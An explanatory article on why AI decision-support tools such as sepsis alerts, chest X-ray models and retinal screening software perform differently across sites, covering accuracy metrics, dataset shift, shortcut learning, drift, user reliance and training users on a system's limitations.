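# Context-specific AI performance and training users on a system's limitations

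## What do context, limits and reliance mean for an AI system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system for decision support takes data about a case and returns an output, such as a risk score or a warning, that a person then acts on. How often the output is right depends on both the system and the setting, including which cases come in, how staff and machines record the data, and what people do after a warning. A tool that works well in one hospital, police force or office can be unreliable in another. Training users on a system's limitations means teaching the people who act on its output about the conditions that make it less reliable. Most of the research comes from medical statistics and experiments on how people handle automated advice, and European Union law covers parts of the subject.

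One example is a hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The software reads each patient's temperature, heart rate and blood results from the electronic record, turns them into a score, and pages a nurse when the score passes a set level. The nurse examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor.

### What an accuracy figure describes

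Suppose the hospital runs the alert on 1,000 patients and later checks who developed sepsis. (These are made-up numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| No alert | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The basic performance measures follow from this table and the scores behind it:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert catches: 70 of 100, or 70%.
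- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom no alert goes off: 720 of 900, or 80%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 70 of 250, or 28%.
- The operating threshold is the score above which the alert goes off; a lower one would catch more of the 100 and add to the 180 false alarms.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
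- Calibration is the match between predicted risk and what happens: of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should develop sepsis.

A nurse who has just received an alert mostly needs the positive predictive value, which is the proportion of alerts that are correct. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that sensitivity is calculated among patients who have the outcome, and nobody knows yet whether this patient is one of them.

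Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the alert gets right, is 79% in the table. An alert that never went off would reach 90% and catch nobody, a problem that *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* describes for rare conditions in general. Accuracy also doesn't show which errors a system makes. Van Calster and colleagues give a real example, the ADNEX model, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX caught 414 of the cancers and raised 164 false alarms. Its accuracy was also 79%, but its sensitivity was 95% and its positive predictive value 72%, so it performs very differently from the made-up sepsis alert.

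Those ADNEX numbers hold at a threshold of 10%, which is a medical judgement. It means doctors will accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets the right one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% (19 false alarms per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers) when asked. Two hospitals could therefore have good reasons to run the same software at different thresholds, and they would get different sensitivities and shares of false alarms.

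A model can have a good AUROC and still give useless risk estimates, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the model's AUROC would stay at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

All of these measures are calculated from particular patients, so the same software can get different values on a different set of patients. Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. AUROC depends on how alike the patients are, because similar patients tend to get similar scores, which makes them harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUROC on the original test images was 0.78. When researchers compared fracture patients only with non-fracture patients of similar age,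 sex, build and symptoms, the same model's AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the original AUROC had come from differences in which patients were X-rayed on which machines.

The accuracy of language models similarly depends on the test set. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers rewrote medical exam questions so that the correct choice became "none of the other answers". The questions still tested the same medical knowledge, but the accuracy of leading models dropped, by more than a third for some.

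The claim "this alert is 79% accurate" is incomplete unless it specifies the patients and the threshold. Calling a model "validated" is similarly incomplete. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers can take the word as a seal of approval, although many models that have been through some validation still perform poorly. One example is the sepsis model from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside evaluation that found an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised figure.

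### What belongs to a deployment context

The deployment context is everything about the setting that can change how well a system works there: the cases, data sources, equipment, users, procedures and time pressure. For the sepsis alert, the cases are the patients on the ward, who may be mostly elderly or mostly recovering from surgery. The available data depend on how often nurses enter a temperature and how soon doctors order blood tests. The equipment includes the thermometers and the laboratory's analysers. The users are the nurses who receive the page, and their experience is part of the context. The procedures include the hospital's rule for what the nurses must do next, and the time pressure depends on how many other patients are waiting for them.

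Some of these contextual factors change the score, while others change only what follows from it. Two wards with identical patients and records would get the same scores. But if only one has a doctor on call, the same correct alert may save a patient there and have no effect on the other ward. A test on stored records can't detect that difference, which is why Bielick and colleagues count clinical workflows and team dynamics among the things a fixed test set leaves out.

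European law also ties performance to context. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the supplier specifies. If the supplier specified adults and a hospital uses the alert on children, the supplier's performance figures don't cover that use.

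### Limits, failure modes and random errors

A limit is a condition under which performance falls. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* gives the example of an embryo-scoring model trained on data from patients aged 28 to 38, which may do worse for patients over 40. For the sepsis alert, a limit might be the first two days after surgery, when heart rate and white blood cell count can rise for reasons other than infection.

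A failure mode is more specific. It is a particular way a system goes wrong, together with the conditions that cause it. For example, the alert misses a patient with sepsis because paracetamol has brought the fever down. Software that reads clinical notes has failure modes too. Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) note in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* that the abbreviation "PE" can stand for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) or physical examination, among other things. A program that counts clots may therefore count examinations instead.

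The term "failure mode" comes from engineering, where teams list the ways each step in a process can fail and score each one for frequency, severity and the chance that nobody notices. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* applies this method to a clinical workflow that includes an AI system as one step. A hardware failure gets a risk score of 5, while a wrong prediction from an unstable model gets 240. Most of the difference comes from the chance that nobody notices, which is scored 1 for the hardware failure and 10 for the wrong prediction.

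Random errors are those that the system's limits and failure modes don't explain. For example, the alert misses a patient, and nobody can identify anything this patient has in common with the others it missed.

Limits and failure modes can be taught because they give the operator a cue. For example, a nurse can apply the rule "If the patient had surgery yesterday, don't go by the alert alone" before anyone knows whether the alert is right. Random errors give no cue, so a nurse who learns how often they happen may become more careful in general but can't use that knowledge to tell which alerts are wrong.

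Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well people can work out for themselves when an AI is likely to fail. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or compute the answer for no gain or loss. Workers could not learn the task itself, only when Marvin failed. In one version, Marvin always failed on objects that fit a pattern, such as small circles, and only on those. With practice, workers increasingly made the best choice, and they still improved when Marvin got some of the small circles right. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it, and the share of workers who chose well stayed close to 50%.

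That last version still had a strong pattern that someone could have explained to the workers in one sentence, but scattered errors outside the pattern kept most of them from finding it alone. The payoffs may have contributed. With 15% errors outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's verdict there earned workers only 1 cent on average, which gave them little reason to accept it. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes the learning in the clean version look better than it was.

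Not every pattern deserves a place in a training course. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing. For a group of cases *G*,

coverage(*G*) = errors in *G* ÷ all errors

error ratio(*G*) = errors in *G* ÷ correct outputs in *G*

The sepsis table contains 210 errors, made up of 30 missed patients and 180 false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients had recent surgery, and the alert was wrong about 60 of them and right about 40. This group's coverage is 60/210, or 29% of all errors, and its error ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. The alert is wrong about only one in six of the other 900 patients, so the surgery group is worth telling a nurse about. A group with high coverage but a low error ratio ("elderly patients", perhaps) would be too broad to act on. If a group had a high error ratio but tiny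 coverage, the nurse would have to remember it even though it accounted for very few errors.

Stringham and colleagues applied the measures to language models on school mathematics. They grouped problems by the skill each one required and called a group worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-4o had one such group, which contained 11.2% of its errors, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together contained 37.6%. Both models are long out of date, and another way of grouping the problems might have captured more of the errors. Still, most of each model's errors fell outside these groups, so even users who learned the patterns perfectly would have been exposed to the rest.

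### Reliance, appropriate and otherwise

Reliance means acting on a system's output, while trust is an attitude towards the system. A nurse may distrust an AI system's alerts and still have to respond to every one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which takes some ability to tell the difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance more broadly, to include handing an AI system a decision that should have stayed with a person.

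With the sepsis alert, over-reliance can mean giving antibiotics on a false alarm, or leaving a sick patient alone because no alarm came. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves. Under-reliance means dismissing a correct alarm. The nurse doesn't yet know whether an alarm is correct, so has to work with likelihoods. At a positive predictive value of 28%, a page is a good reason to examine the patient, but not a good reason on its own to start treatment.

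Reliance is harder to measure than to define. Suppose a doctor decides that a patient is fine, the system gives no alert, and the patient turns out to have sepsis. Researchers have traditionally counted this as over-reliance because the final decision agrees with a wrong output. A newer approach excludes such cases and counts only those in which the person's first judgement differed from the system's, because only those show whether the advice changed the decision. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach, so two experiments that both report "over-reliance" may have counted different things. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, so there is much less evidence about working nurses and doctors.

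### Who builds, deploys, operates and oversees

The developer builds the sepsis alert. The deployer is the hospital, which puts the alert to use and is accountable for how staff use it. The operator is the nurse who receives the page and acts on it. The overseer is responsible for monitoring the system's decisions and has the authority to question, override or stop them. This might be a senior doctor or, on a small ward, the same nurse.

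The AI Act defines these roles a little differently. In the European Commission's copy, "provider" means the developer, but also a company that has a system built and sells it under its own name. "Deployer" has roughly the sense above. "Operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and does not mean the person at the screen. The list of definitions does not include an overseer.

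Each of these parties knows something different about the alert's limits. The developer knows the training data but hasn't seen the ward. The hospital has records it could use to work out how well the alert performs on its own patients. The nurse knows the patients but sees the alert's errors one at a time and may never learn how a case ended.

The argument for training starts from that last problem. A system's performance varies with context, and users don't see the variation unaided, so someone has to teach them about it before they rely on the system. The hip-fracture model and the Epic alert are evidence that performance varies. Users can miss the variation because an AI system can deliver a wrong answer with full confidence, as *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* stresses, whereas a broken scanner usually looks broken.

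Experiments also suggest that practice alone teaches people little about a system's errors. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports on users of Stall Catchers, an online game in which people judge from videos whether blood in a vessel is flowing or stalled. After working with an AI assistant, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of error it made. In two of the three groups, the researchers had tuned the assistant to do better on one of two kinds of vessel, but 21 of the 33 users in those groups thought it erred equally on both. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate AI agents relative to themselves and expect an agent that is good at one task to be good at others, even after watching it do badly at them.

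Even if users don't know a system's limitations, the claim that teaching them will help needs its own evidence. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) offers an early encouraging sign. In the study, people commanded units in a combat game alongside an AI that stopped attacking under certain hidden conditions, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood these conditions chose better when to switch the AI on, and some could lure enemies out of the corner to prevent the failure. However, the researchers had planted the failures and knew exactly what there was to understand, whereas a hospital that buys a sepsis alert has to find its failure modes before it can teach them.

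## Why does the same system work well in one place and badly in another?

Developers train a prediction model on records of past cases. Each record pairs inputs, written *X* (such as the pixels of an X-ray, or a patient's age and blood results), with an outcome, written *Y* (such as whether the patient had pneumonia). Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. That fit depends on the patients, machines and record-keeping habits that produced the records. At a hospital where any of these differ, the model may do worse, and how it goes wrong depends on what differs.

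### Three kinds of dataset shift

Statisticians describe a collection of cases by its joint distribution, *P*(*X*, *Y*), which gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. Dataset shift means that the joint distribution in use differs from the one in the developer's data. The distribution factors in two ways:

*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*X*) × *P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y*) × *P*(*X* | *Y*)

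Here *P*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and *P*(*X* | *Y*) describes what the inputs look like among patients with a given outcome. There are three standard kinds of shift, depending on which factor changes:

- In covariate shift, *P*(*X*) changes and *P*(*Y* | *X*) stays the same. The hospital sees older patients, but a 70-year-old with a given set of results has the same risk as anywhere else.
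- In label shift, *P*(*Y*) changes and *P*(*X* | *Y*) stays the same. More patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray.
- In concept shift, *P*(*Y* | *X*) changes. Patients with identical inputs have a different chance of the outcome, perhaps because one hospital treats them earlier or its doctors diagnose the disease more readily.

Suppose the hospital leaves the model and its operating threshold alone. The effects are then as follows.

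| | Sensitivity and specificity | Calibration | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | Can change, because the mix of easy and hard cases changes | Survives only if the model's risk estimates were right for every kind of patient, including kinds that were rare in training | Their number changes with the inputs |
| Label shift | Stay the same | Fails: estimates are too high where the outcome is rarer | A larger share are false where the outcome is rarer |
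| Concept shift | Can change | Fails | Their number stays the same if the inputs do, but the share that are correct changes |

Concept shift is the hardest to notice. An alarm depends only on the inputs, so if those stay the same, the system raises exactly as many alarms as before. A hospital can't detect the shift by counting alarms and has to find out what happened to the patients.

Real hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) compared chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The average patient was 63 years old at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 47 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to be moved to the radiology department.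 Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. Part of that gap arose because the researchers labeled Mount Sinai's images with software that counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two datasets used.

Even when the patients are identical, the inputs (*X*) can change because different machines record them differently. One public collection of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) has 360 measurements per second, and another has 1,000. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, warn of "catastrophic performance drops" at hospitals with different recording machines unless software first converts the signals to a common format.

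### Why a rarer condition means more false alarms

The effect of label shift on alarms can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose two clinics each use a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. The condition affects 20% of patients at one clinic and 2% at the other.

| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
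| Correct alarms (80% of them) | 160 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 160 of 240, or 67% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The general formula for positive predictive value (PPV) is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. The software is equally good at both clinics in the sense that it catches the same share of sick patients and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones. But staff at the first clinic deal with one false alarm for every two correct ones, and staff at the second deal with about six for every correct one. Silence, on the other hand, is more reassuring at the second clinic, where the system misses 4 of the 886 patients it doesn't flag, compared with 40 of 760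 at the first.

The second clinic could raise the operating threshold. If that lifted specificity to 98% and cut sensitivity to 60%, the system would raise 12 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so 38% of its alarms would be correct. But it would miss 8 of the 20 sick patients instead of 4.

Label shift distorts risk estimates too. The correction uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To convert an estimate from one clinic to another, its odds are multiplied by the second clinic's overall odds of the condition divided by the first's. For example, a model calibrated at 20% prevalence might give a patient a 50% risk, which is odds of 1. For a clinic with 2% prevalence, the multiplier is (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.80), or about 0.08, so a patient there with the same inputs has a risk of about 7.5%.

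In the X-ray study, Zech and colleagues trained a model on NIH images and set its threshold separately for each hospital so that it caught 95% of pneumonia cases at both. Its specificity was similar, at 25% for the NIH and 21% for Mount Sinai. Yet 1.5% of its alarms were correct at the NIH and 40% at Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai's figure was higher mainly because 34% of its patients had pneumonia, and an alarm added little information at either hospital.

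The same arithmetic applies to a much more accurate system. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on Google's software for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. The software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. Only 3.7% of the patients with readable images had severe disease, so just 51% of the software's flags for it were correct. The flags are still useful, because a flagged patient has about a 1 in 2 chance of having severe disease, compared with about 1 in 27 for all patients with readable images.

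### How the mix of cases changes sensitivity

The calculation for the two clinics assumed that sensitivity and specificity were the same in both, which is often wrong. Severe disease is usually easier to detect than mild disease. Suppose the system catches 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. If three-quarters of a hospital's cases are severe, overall sensitivity is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%, or 80%. If only a quarter are severe, it is 60%, even though the software detects each kind of case as well as before. At 60% sensitivity, the clinic with 20 sick patients would get 12 correct alarms instead of 16, and with 98 false alarms, only 11% of its alarms would be correct.

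Specificity depends on the mix of patients who don't have the condition. A system for detecting pneumonia will probably raise fewer false alarms among healthy adults having a routine X-ray than among patients with heart failure, whose lungs can also look cloudy. Medical statisticians call these changes spectrum effects. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI, lists them beside prevalence as something readers need to know before interpreting a performance figure. The hip-fracture model's lower AUROC among similar patients is a related case.

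Published results for Google's retinal software also vary. In earlier studies collected by Brant and colleagues, its sensitivity for moderate or worse disease was 96.9% in a Thai study of stored images and between 89% and 93% in two groups of Indian patients tested prospectively. The studies used different cameras and designs, so the mix of patients may explain only part of the difference.

### Shortcut learning

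A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlated with the outcome in the training records but isn't a sign of the disease. The best-known example comes from the other results of the pneumonia study.

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained a neural network with a standard 2018 design on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each version on new patients from the same hospitals and on images from elsewhere. The NIH model had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai model had an AUROC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 at the NIH. The model trained on both seemed far better, with an AUROC of 0.931 on a mixture of new patients from the two, but it fell to 0.815 in Indiana.

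Most of that 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients with pneumonia above those without it, and in the mixed test set most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUROC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the combined model within one hospital at a time, so that recognising the hospital gave no advantage, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the single-hospital models.

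The researchers trained a neural network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and these tokens differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images could explain this.

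The researchers then tested whether unequal rates of pneumonia encouraged the shortcut. They assembled five groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC on new patients from both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
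| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the outcome, the better the models scored on the hospitals that supplied their training data. None of this improvement carried over to Indiana. The right-hand column suggests that the models got worse there, but this is less certain because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases. The growing gap between the two columns is much better supported.

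Training a separate model for each hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

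Some shortcuts raise a model's test scores at almost any hospital but make it less useful for diagnosis. Doctors often treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays that show the condition often show a drain too. A model that relies on drains would do well on stored images from almost any hospital, but it could miss pneumothorax in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and hasn't been treated. An external test set would not expose this problem unless someone analysed the patients without drains separately. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which a network trained on the NIH images had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without.

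### Shortcuts in newer medical models

Many medical AI systems now use foundation models, which developers train on large, broad datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find shortcuts in these models, although the size of the problem varies widely between them.

Pedersen and colleagues examined MedCLIP, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. For pneumothorax, its AUROC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than in the older network. However, the model was overconfident, and its confidence rose when drains were present, a pattern consistent with a shortcut. The small gap may also be partly an artefact of labelling errors, which could hide a larger difference by mixing the two groups. An automatic tool had labelled drains in the images without pneumothorax, and when the researchers checked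 five of the images labelled "no drain", three had one.

*RoentMod* (2025) used artificially altered X-rays to test what models respond to. Both foundation models and more conventional ones treated one disease as evidence of others, so people who were sicker overall got higher scores for every condition. This shortcut would exaggerate risk in a hospital with very sick patients. Adding the altered images to the training data removed the shortcut, and in external tests the retrained model did better on five of six conditions.

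There is more evidence in pathology, where models analyse scanned slides of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a recognisable signature on every slide. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found this signature in the internal representations of all ten models they tested. When a classifier built on one of these models got the cancer type wrong, the errors were traceable to images of other cancer types from the same medical centre.

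A model can encode which hospital an image came from without relying on that information. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore measured whether the hospital or the tissue type mattered more. For each small image taken from a slide, they checked whether the model treated it as more similar to the same type of tissue from another hospital or to a different type from the same hospital. In their main test, on tumour and normal tissue, the tissue type mattered more for the typical image in 13 of 20 models. But in every model, the hospital mattered at least as much for some images, from 9% in the best model to 99% in the worst. Models that did better on this measure also tended to lose less accuracy when a shortcut was available.

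Larger training sets seem to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes Kömen and colleagues' evaluation of 20 pathology models, in which models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69). None was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the models' internal representations together did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. A newer model may therefore rely on fewer shortcuts, but a hospital that buys one can't assume it relies on none.

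### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A system can also fail because of the room, the internet connection or the rules around it. The standard example is Google's retinal software in Thailand. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article, explains the software's appeal. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. The software could detect signs of disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

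For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics to see how the system worked in practice. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, so some photographs came out dark or blurred. The developers had set the system to reject low-quality images to avoid unreliable diagnoses, and it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs.

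Under the study's original rules, a patient whose image the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean time off work and a long journey. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye. The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections held up the queue. One nurse reported that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

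These problems can all occur without the software misdiagnosing anybody. Poor photographs are a form of covariate shift, but a slow connection and a long trip to a specialist don't appear in *P*(*X*, *Y*). Standard accuracy figures can miss even the poor photographs. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review that found about 31 studies of AI eye screening had excluded ungradable images from their results. Such studies measure how often the software is right when it gives an answer, but clinics also need to know how often it fails to give an answer.

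The researchers reduced the burden without changing the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a new rule under which eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records and referred the patient only if necessary. The researchers also saw benefits during their fieldwork. Nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner, and one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

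Later accuracy results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image, with about the same specificity. Even so, 31.5% of patients needed a referral because of disease, poor vision or an ungradable image. In 2024, Google announced that it would license the model to partners in India and Thailand, which aim to provide 6 million screenings over ten years.

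Ungradable images remain a problem. The software had screened about 600,000 patients in India by the time Brant and colleagues, who include Google staff, studied it there. In a sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites, it rejected 20.9% as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for human graders. The software's rejection rate was 14.9% for patients aged 60 or younger and 32.5% for older ones, so a clinic with mostly elderly patients can expect a much higher referral rate than average. The study's accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because it included only images on which all three graders had reached a consensus.

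A looser quality filter can instead lead software to clear patients who have the disease. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested a different company's software in ten Danish general practices. The software flagged none of the photographs as poor quality, but human checkers judged 18.6% of them ungradable. It missed 5 of 19 eyes with retinopathy, and 2 of those were in images that the checkers had rejected. The sensitivity of 74% is very uncertain because there were so few cases, and the software was an older type that looked only for red spots on the retina. A patient it wrongly cleared would have gone home reassured, unlike the Thai patients, who knew they had no result.

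The setting also affects whether a correct result helps the patient. In a Rwandan trial described in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, 51.5% of patients attended their referral appointment when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grader. A clinic with the same software but a slow connection could lose some of that benefit.

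### Drift over time

A system that worked well when a hospital bought it may also stop working well as conditions there change, a problem called drift. Brant and colleagues list changes in how staff take images, in machine calibration and in the patient population as possible causes. They add that an update meant to improve the software can accidentally make it worse. A new scanner could have a similar effect. If Mount Sinai replaced the machines in its emergency department, a model that had learned to recognise the old ones would immediately lose that shortcut.

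The researchers monitored the Indian programme by taking a random sample of images about once a quarter and having specialists grade them. Their main results pool images from 2019 to 2023, so they would not show a gradual decline within that period.

Drift can also happen because staff respond to the alarms. Suppose the system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity warns of a complication that doctors can prevent with early treatment. Among 1,000 patients, 200 would develop the complication if nobody acted. The system flags 160 of them, along with 80 patients who would not. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 160 complications.

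| | If nobody had acted | In the records afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm, complication | 160 | 80 |
| Alarm, no complication | 80 | 160 |
| No alarm, complication | 40 | 40 |
| No alarm, no complication | 720 | 720 |
| Share of alarms that look correct | 67% | 33% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent specificity | 90% | 82% |

The system has helped prevent 80 complications, but it seems to have become much worse. Patients with the same inputs are now less likely to have complications because they get treatment, a change known as concept shift. If the hospital retrained the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, the new version would learn that such patients are at lower risk. It might stop flagging them, doctors might stop treating them early, and the complications would return.

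Acting on alarms can make a system look better too. If doctors order a diagnostic test only for patients whom the system flags, the cases it misses never enter the records, and its apparent sensitivity approaches 100%. Similarly, police officers who patrol an area because a model predicted crime there will record offences that they would otherwise have missed. If the force then retrains the model on those records, it will predict more crime in that area and the area will get more patrols, whether or not crime there has increased.

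## How much does performance vary between sites, and how can a site measure it before use?

Sepsis alerts are useful for studying how much a system's performance varies between sites, because hundreds of US hospitals run the same few models and several research groups have compared the models' scores with patient outcomes. Most of these studies examine the two models that Epic has built into its health-record software.

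### Epic's first sepsis model at one hospital

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The software scored every patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital chose the score that would set off an alert. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2021, the university's *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre.

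The medical centre's alert went off at a score of 6. At that threshold, the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Of the 843 sepsis patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one whose treatment the alert might have speeded up.

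Part of the gap between the two AUROCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The hospital's choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC is calculated across all possible thresholds.

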